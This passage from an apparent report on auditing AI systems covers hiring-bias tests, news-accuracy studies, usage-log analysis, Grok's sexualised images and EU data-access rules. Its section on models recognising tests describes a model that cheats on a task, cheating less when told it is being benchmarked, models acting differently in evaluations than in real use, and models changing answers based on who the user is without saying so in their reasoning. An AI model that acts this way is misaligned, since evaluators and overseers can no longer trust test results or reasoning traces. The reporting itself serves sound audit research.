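Unlike *Gender Shades*, which compared different people's faces, a paired test can isolate a single feature. These tests usually study hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 language models the role of a hiring manager and showed them fictitious candidates for 6,006 real US job postings. Each posting had four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

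Only the pairs with different verdicts carry information about bias. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the White-named candidate alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black-named candidate alone in 443. The gap is

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

in favour of White names. In the other 94 percent of pairs, the name made no difference. Because four pairs share each posting, the researchers worked out the uncertainty by resampling whole postings, which gave a range of 1.8 to 2.4 points. An earlier field experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, had found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

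None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. The study shows that an audit of an old model may not predict even the direction of bias in newer ones.

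Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found less evidence of bias in a second study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 comparisons between demographic groups that they had planned in advance survived a correction for multiple tests. The two studies share only one model, and the second pooled the results from all five of its models, so the findings do not necessarily conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran were also more cautious about interpreting a null result. They planted artificial biases in the triage rankings to learn what they could detect. A planted bias of 0.50 was recovered as 0.48, but they could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Finding no bias in this test is therefore good evidence against a large bias, but a small one could go undetected.

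The researchers also found that a test's design can easily create a false result. When models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured. In another part of the study, rewording the instructions appeared to produce a sizeable penalty for Black names. The researchers then noticed that the two groups had received different applications, and the penalty disappeared once they accounted for this.

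These gaps come from tests that gave a model a one-paragraph instruction and an invented résumé. An employer may write longer instructions, set a different threshold or use the model only to sort applications. Real résumés also reveal race and class through schools, neighbourhoods and hobbies, which a test that changes only names will miss. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that a recruiter's scepticism and the organisation around the recruiter can both alter the effect of a biased output. A 2-point gap in the model's outputs could therefore be smaller or larger in the employer's decisions.

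### Questions about the news

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a common set of news questions in 14 languages. They assessed about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

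The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. Some assistants named Francis as the current pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. The BBC had run a smaller test on its own a few months earlier, using 100 questions, and found significant problems in 51 percent of answers. Its journalists saw some improvement in the later, larger test.

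The 20 percent figure is closer than the 45 percent figure to the share of AI news answers that are false, because the 45 percent includes answers with missing or misattributed sources, which can still be true. The journalists told the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and it gave the assistants more chances to misattribute something. The broadcasters know their own reporting better than anyone, but they compete with these products for audiences, so a replication by raters with no stake in the outcome would be useful.

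Even so, this test is closer to ordinary use than CCDH's, because people do ask chatbots who the pope is. Its findings are good evidence that readers who relied on these assistants in mid-2025 regularly encountered errors. Surveys would be needed to find out how many readers believed the errors or acted on them.

### The argument over representative prompts

Companies often respond to a damaging test by saying that real users do not behave like the testers. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* applies the same criticism to developers' own tests. It argues that test results may correlate poorly with behaviour after release because the chosen prompts may be untypical or miss failures that nobody anticipated, and because models may behave differently when they infer that they are being tested. OpenAI's alternative starts from real conversations.

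Some direct evidence now supports the criticism. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so an outsider who saw only the test results would have thought the models less safe than they were. Outsiders could not check this finding without OpenAI's production records.

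The testers' best reply is that an unrepresentative prompt can still be reasonable to test. Very few conversations involve a suicidal 13-year-old, so a random sample would catch hardly any, while a script can test that case directly. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, is unconvinced by sampling random interactions because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to find ways to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting that it is being observed.

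The objection is valid against anyone who presents CCDH's 53 percent as the share of teenagers' chats that turn dangerous. It does little to weaken the finding that ChatGPT would write a suicide note for a child, because one such reply shows that a safeguard failed. A company that thinks the prompts are extremely rare could publish how often its users send similar ones.

### Models that recognise a test

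A recruiter who spots a fake résumé may treat it differently, and language models can now detect many tests. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded "I think you're testing me" during a clumsy check for political flattery. By December 2026, such suspicion was routine in at least one pre-release test, which AISI described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技.

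A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion, so Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated behavioural tests to look for an effect on its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model classified 43 percent of the transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse.

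In one small experiment, a model cheated less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7 percent. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The results come from a single task, and the post calls them very tentative.

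Hsu and Arnesen found a different pattern in their six models. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation moved the rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. Testers should therefore be more concerned about whether a model can infer what they are looking for than about whether it can detect a test.

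Bias tests are particularly easy for models to recognise. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under names of different races. The models ranked them equal every time and, when asked to describe the purpose in their own words, identified a fairness test 89 percent of the time. The models may have ranked the applications equal because they recognised the test, or because the qualifications were identical, since they also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Giving the candidates different qualifications hid the purpose much better, with only 2 percent of the models' descriptions mentioning fairness or bias.

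The researchers' choice of question also affected how much recognition they found. When a multiple-choice question offered "fairness test" as an option, models picked it for 70 percent of the disguised sets and 74 percent of sets with no racial contrast. A high recognition rate can therefore come from the question testers use to measure it.

A model may also change its behaviour depending on who it thinks is asking. In August 2026, Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models* by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. They gave Claude 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's email address. The identities were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. In tasks unrelated to identity, Claude predicted its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated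 its chance of solving hard problems, graded other replies and handled borderline requests.

The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 points less confident that it would act as it had predicted than with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. It also marked replies 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects for some individuals were much larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predicted behaviour fell by 5 points and its suspicion of borderline requests fell by 7.3 points. With the linguist Emily Bender, its suspicion rose by 14 points and its substantive help fell by 13 points.

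Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. When she was the apparent user, 22 models were less confident about their own behaviour, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, mentioned recognising the user in 30 percent of its reasoning traces. The latest Claude and GPT models almost never did, even when their answers still changed, so an auditor who reads their reasoning will usually find no sign of special treatment.

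This probably matters little for a test like CCDH's, which used invented teenagers on ordinary accounts. It matters more for a well-known researcher working from an institutional address. The invented employees of AI organisations, whose names the models could not have known, produced smaller shifts in the same direction as their famous colleagues. The effect also matters for testers who use a model as a rater, because the grades can depend on whose account requests them. Testers can reduce both problems by using plain accounts with no history and repeating a sample of prompts under several identities.

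### When testing breaks the rules

Testers who create accounts under invented identities, or who persistently try to make a chatbot misbehave, may break a company's terms of service. In the United States, the criminal risk has fallen since 2014, when Sandvig and colleagues worried that fake accounts could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sandvig and several other researchers challenged the law in court, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the act.

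A company can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract. X, the social media company, sued CCDH in 2023 over how it had collected posts for research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish CCDH for its criticism, and X appealed. A university or small charity might reasonably avoid a test that could lead to such a lawsuit, even if it expected to win.

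*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to give researchers two protections. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect the same people from losing their accounts, because automated misuse detection cannot easily distinguish a researcher who asks for dangerous advice from a user who wants it. Deciding who is acting in good faith is difficult, and the paper suggests that companies could leave this to independent reviewers. A company that decided for itself could favour friendly researchers.

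Such promises are common in computer security, where companies invite outsiders to report flaws and often pay them. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that runs many of these schemes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Some AI developers also pay for reports about their models, within narrow limits. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to \$25,000 for a reliable way to defeat its safeguards against questions about weapons of mass destruction. Google's scheme for AI products, launched that October, pays for attacks such as one that makes an assistant leak a user's data. The scheme excludes harmful content, which Google asks people to report through the feedback buttons in its products.

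Someone who finds that a chatbot gives bad advice to distressed teenagers, or scores Black applicants differently, therefore gets no reward from either scheme. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting all kinds of flaws and a central body to pass the reports on. The central body would help because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's model often works on others, and testers now have to find the right contact at each company.

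## Records of real use

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as 13-year-olds to test how ChatGPT answered 60 chosen prompts. Only OpenAI's logs could show how often real teenagers send similar prompts. Companies publish some statistics from their logs, and some users give researchers their own chats. When a system posts its output in public, outsiders can collect and count it. Since October 2025, European law has also let some researchers request internal data from the largest platforms.

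### Summarising chats without showing them to staff

Even the companies find their own logs hard to study. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that people tell chatbots private things, reading distressing conversations is hard on staff, and no team could read millions of messages a day. They also say that companies hesitate to publish usage data because it could help competitors.

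Clio is the system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. Language models do the reading, and staff see only descriptions of large groups of conversations. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a large sample and answers a fixed question, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts, such as the number of turns.
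2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the answers into groups. It starts with a set number of centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
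5. For each remaining group, a language model reads some of the conversations and writes a title and summary, again without private details. A further check by a model removes any group whose summary still contains them.
6. Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, in a hierarchy. An analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy".

To test the method, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the right categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which are less focused than artificial ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about \$49, so a large company can afford to do this.

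Clio can find problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic used it to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that would not have been visible in any single conversation.

The fourth step protects privacy but also hides rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group too small to keep. At that threshold, if 30 people in a sample of a million conversations asked about replacing salt with bromide, Clio would drop their group or merge it into a larger one with a harmless title such as "dietary advice". The published results also leave out business customers, so they would not include a recruiter's software that runs on Claude.

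Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee, which Tamkin and colleagues say is difficult to provide for free-text summaries. They rely instead on tests, including an audit of 5,000 conversations in which none of the resulting groups contained private information.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. The third column shows how many people each percentage implies, given that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

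| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them twice. OpenAI says the figures are initial estimates that may change materially as its methods improve.

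These figures estimate exposure, not harm. Many of the 1.2 million people with suicidal plans were presumably in danger before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have got useful help there. The table does show that real users have large numbers of conversations like those in CCDH's test, though it doesn't show how many of these users are children.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that broke its own guidelines by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and by about 80 percent in those about emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates in real use before or after the update. A 65 percent cut could lower the failure rate from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, a large difference with a million people a week at risk. OpenAI did publish scores on deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide, where compliance rose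 from 77 to 91 percent, but it cautioned that the error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. Clinicians who judged whether replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so some of the remaining failures are matters of opinion.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined a less visible harm, the potential for a chatbot to weaken users' judgement. The researchers searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to let the chatbot make their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Because the researchers could seldom tell from a chat log what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes.

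A small model first removed conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe". About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. In one group of such conversations, users described being stalked or watched by conspirators, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

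The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. A chatbot popular with programmers will therefore look safer overall than one that people use mainly for personal advice, even if both would give identical replies to the same messages. Anthropic's percentages also aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted users and messages.

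Some logs contained evidence that the damage had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, for instance by acting on a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed. In another 0.018 percent, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted for them. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. This is plausible only if nearly all the conversations the model flagged were genuine cases.

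Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also got a thumbs-up from users more often than average, so a company that looked for this problem in its complaints would miss much of it. Among conversations users submitted with feedback, the share with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed.

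More recent company figures come from the reports that large platforms must publish under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70 percent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform, so the real number may be higher.

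### Why most flags can be wrong

All of these statistics depend on a classifier, a model that decides whether each conversation belongs in a category. When the category is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct identifications. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote and compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

Suppose that 0.1 percent of conversations are truly dangerous. The classifier catches 90 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

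| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags about 1.1 percent of conversations, eleven times the true rate, and only 90 of its 1,089 flags (8 percent) are correct. A company that published the flagged share without correcting it would greatly exaggerate the danger.

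The correction is the one that testers use when an AI model rates the replies in a scripted test:

$$p = \frac{F - (1 - s_p)}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

Here $p$ is the true rate, $F$ the flagged share, $s_e$ the sensitivity and $s_p$ the specificity. In the example,

$$p = \frac{0.01089 - 0.01}{0.90 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.00089}{0.89} = 0.001$$

which is the 0.1 percent we started with.

For rare events, though, this calculation requires knowing the specificity almost exactly. If the specificity were 99.05 percent, the same flagged share would imply a true rate of 0.16 percent. At 98.95 percent it would imply 0.04 percent, and at 98.9 percent it would imply a negative rate, which is impossible. Reviewers would have to check about 150,000 harmless conversations by hand to measure the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points.

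Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If reviewers read 1,000 of them and find 83 genuine cases, they can multiply that 8.3 percent by the flagged share and divide by the sensitivity. The result is again 0.1 percent, with a margin of error from about 0.08 to 0.12 percent. They still need to know the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because only about one in every 9,900 unflagged conversations is a missed case.

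To correct a company's published figure for classifier errors, an outsider needs the share of conversations flagged, the classifier's sensitivity, and either its specificity or the result of a hand check of the flagged conversations. The outsider also needs to know whether the company has already made the correction. The error rates should come from the same kind of conversations as the published figure, because a classifier that mistakes crime fiction for real threats will have a lower specificity among novelists than among programmers.

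Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per message or per user. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week has about a 1 percent chance of at least one false flag that week. That is about 14 times the share of users who OpenAI estimated showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's announcement explains the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, but it doesn't give error rates or explain how the company used messages to estimate the number of users, so readers can't check whether its estimates are close to the truth.

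Anthropic's classifier must be far more specific than the one in the example. It rated only 0.076 percent of conversations as severe for reality distortion, so even if all those ratings were wrong, it made fewer than eight such errors per 10,000 conversations. But four errors per 10,000 would make more than half of the severe cases false. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This suggests that gross errors are rare, but the measure counts a "severe" rating as a success when the human chose "moderate". They also found that the first filter missed a little over 10 percent of relevant conversations. The 95 percent confidence interval for adopted false beliefs, 0.045 to 0.052 percent, is narrow because the sample is huge, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in rating or filtering.

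### Chats that users hand over

The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. Users can supply such records through data donation, which does not depend on a company's goodwill or a court order.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, for example by drawing them into a delusion. The researchers collected logs through a survey, which they advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. In separate interviews, many of the participants gave accounts that matched their logs.

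A complete log shows the order of events, which helps researchers judge cause. They can check whether the chatbot or the user introduced a strange idea, and what the chatbot wrote as the idea grew. In Anthropic's much larger study, the most common pattern was that users sought out the distortion and built on it while Claude agreed with them. Anthropic's staff had only summaries, but donated logs let people outside a company examine the same question in full conversations.

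The 19 logs cannot show how common such delusions are, because the researchers kept only logs that appeared to contain them. They also left out non-English logs and files they could not easily read. Several donors had already told their stories to the press, so the sample probably overrepresents dramatic cases.

Some of the worst cases are unlikely to appear in volunteered chats. Someone who still believes what the chatbot told them has no reason to answer an advertisement about chatbot harm. People who have died cannot volunteer, and others will have deleted their chats or be too ashamed to share them.

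The sample also had no comparison group. Suppose the chatbot flattered the user in 80 percent of the donated logs. That would point to flattery as a cause if the rate were 20 percent among similar heavy users who came to no harm, but not if it were 75 percent. Researchers could measure that rate by recruiting unharmed users of the same age who used the same product for similar hours. They have less reason to share months of private conversation, so a study would probably have to pay them.

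Written accounts are easier to collect than logs. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) drew on 185 reports, some from users and some from people who knew them, and its raters found delusions in 102. Second-hand reports can cover people who are too ill to speak for themselves or don't accept that anything is wrong. But a sister or friend may never have seen what the chatbot wrote, and complaints gathered from social media have the same weakness. To protect privacy, the researchers have not released the original accounts, so other teams must apply for access to a version without identifying details.

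Self-selection also affects collections of ordinary chats. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's logs with WildChat and LMSYS-1M-Chat, two public datasets of chatbot conversations that researchers often use. WildChat contained many requests for help writing prompts for image generators, while LMSYS-1M-Chat had more conversations in which people were testing what the models could do. Coding made up 15 to 25 percent of conversations in all three datasets. An estimate of the rate of emotional dependence based on either public dataset would reflect an unusual group of users.

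### Counting Grok's pictures

Outsiders sometimes don't need a company's logs because the system's output is public. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts images on X. Around the end of 2025, it gained a feature that let users alter photographs of real people. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, users could type "put her in a bikini" under a woman's picture and Grok would post the result.

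CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from those that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. With help from AI tools, CCDH classified 12,995 of the images as sexualised, or 65 percent. Grok had made about 4.6 million images in that period, so the estimated total was

$$4{,}600{,}000 \times \frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

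The New York Times (2026) reported that the sample included 101 sexualised images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the same calculation gives about 23,000 such images in total, or one every 41 seconds.

Random sampling makes this estimate much stronger than most outside evidence about AI harms. The sampling error on the 3 million figure is only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it rests on 101 images. With a sample of 1,000, CCDH would have found about five such images, and the range would have been 7,500 to 54,000.

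Classification errors could matter more than chance. If the tools wrongly labelled even one image in 400 as a sexualised child, about half of the 101 would be mistakes, so reviewers need to look at every flagged image in a category this rare and serious. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than "abusive". Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Some may have agreed, and others may appear in hundreds of images, so three million is not a count of victims.

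The New York Times separately used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok posted in the first week of January, and another to judge whether they were sexual. Its staff reviewed a selection by hand. The Decoder gives a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or at least 200,000 a day. CCDH's broader count, which also included men and children, was about 270,000 a day. The two teams used different methods and got similar numbers, so classification errors seem unlikely to explain most of either count.

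X restricted the feature on 14 January. According to Particle.news, the measures that month included limiting image tools to paying users, blocking the feature in places where it was illegal, and banning edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app still undressed real people after the change on X. Images made in the app are not automatically public, so a later count of images on X could fall just because users had moved to the app.

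Several countries banned Grok, and in December 2026 the European Union was still investigating X over the images. Scott and Jahangir read the risk assessment that X published that year under the Digital Services Act. In it, X acknowledged that AI features can make intimate fakes cheaper to produce, but mostly treated the fakes as material that people make elsewhere and post on X. CCDH's estimate of the images made with Grok shows how much the assessment left out.

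### Requesting data under Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts. To get internal data, they first need a regulator to vet them and approve the request. The rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported.

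*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists the conditions for access. The regulator handles most requests because so many platforms have their European base in Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they can keep the data secure and need all the data they ask for, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections and children, or the steps platforms take against them. Applicants need not be based in the EU.

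A researcher can apply to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its European base. The home regulator only gives an opinion, and the regulator in the platform's country decides whether to approve the application. If it approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data. A researcher who wants to compare several platforms has to file a separate application for each.

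In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying with a colleague for TikTok data to study how paid political content spread on the platform during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect through TikTok's own research tool, and for internal material such as reported content and moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later.

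The application failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers worked full time at two Dutch universities, but they did not prove that they qualified because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. The regulator also wanted more evidence of data security and commercial independence, and a better justification for the data and time periods they had chosen. Two of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal case that needs their university's lawyers and security staff. This advice is sensible but favours large universities over small research groups.

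By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Later accounts conflict on whether anyone had obtained internal data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), published on 4 September, reported that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to investigate the AI summaries in Google Search. But on 16 September Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk that regulators had not yet approved any request for internal data, according to Bruns's summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's own account, from the week the rules took effect, describes only requesting figures on how many people still visit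 websites after a search. Almost a year after the rules began, very few researchers, if any, had obtained internal data.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, partly over researchers' right to access public data. The Commission's reasoning became public the following month, when a committee of the US House of Representatives posted the decision on X as supposed proof of censorship (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

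Article 40 now covers at least part of one chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. The duties begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that it is still unsettled whether the designation covers ordinary chat, where ChatGPT may answer without searching the web. They think ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers may be able to request data on how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not on how it responds to suicidal users.

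The right to public data will be less useful for ChatGPT than for X, since most of ChatGPT's replies appear only on one person's screen. But a request for internal data could be modest. A vetted researcher could check OpenAI's estimates of users in distress without reading any conversations, but would need the flagged share, the proportion of real cases that the flagging catches, and the results of a manual check of the flags.

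## Investigations of single systems with inside access

Outside researchers have struggled to get internal data from the largest platforms, even with a legal right to request it. Some investigators have had more success by studying one system and getting its records from a hospital that used it, a government that ran it or the company that built it. With those records, they can compare the system's decisions with what happened to people, and sometimes work out why the system went wrong.

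### A health score that predicted spending

US hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products. They worked with a large academic hospital that used the software and had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White ones.

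The software calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers linked the scores to each patient's costs, diagnoses and test results in the following year.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

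The developer had trained the software to predict how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors all contribute. If $R$ is the risk score, $C$ the cost in the following year, $H$ the number of chronic conditions and $E$ an average, they found that

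$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}] \quad \text{but} \quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. Anyone who checked the predictions against cost, the developer's chosen target, would have wrongly concluded that the software was fair.

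The outputs alone would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold, so an auditor who compared selection rates might have thought the software favoured them. A paired test that changed only a patient's race would have shown no difference, because race was not an input. The researchers found the bias only by comparing the scores with a measure of health that the software was not designed to predict.

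To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised Black patients' share of those above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A hospital could not expect the full increase from the simulation just by retraining the software. The simulation produced a larger change partly because it used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict in advance. When the researchers trained their own models, changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent.

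The doctors' review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. An auditor should therefore be sceptical when a company says that a human makes the final decision, and should ask for records of what those humans decided.

All the patients came from one hospital and had insurance, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the mechanism probably does because predicting cost was standard industry practice. A professional review of the ten most widely used algorithms had judged them by how well they predicted cost.

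### How Dutch investigators got the records

Obermeyer and colleagues could study the software because a customer cooperated. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, contacted dozens of European cities before one, Rotterdam, gave it similar access to a welfare system. The city had used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year.

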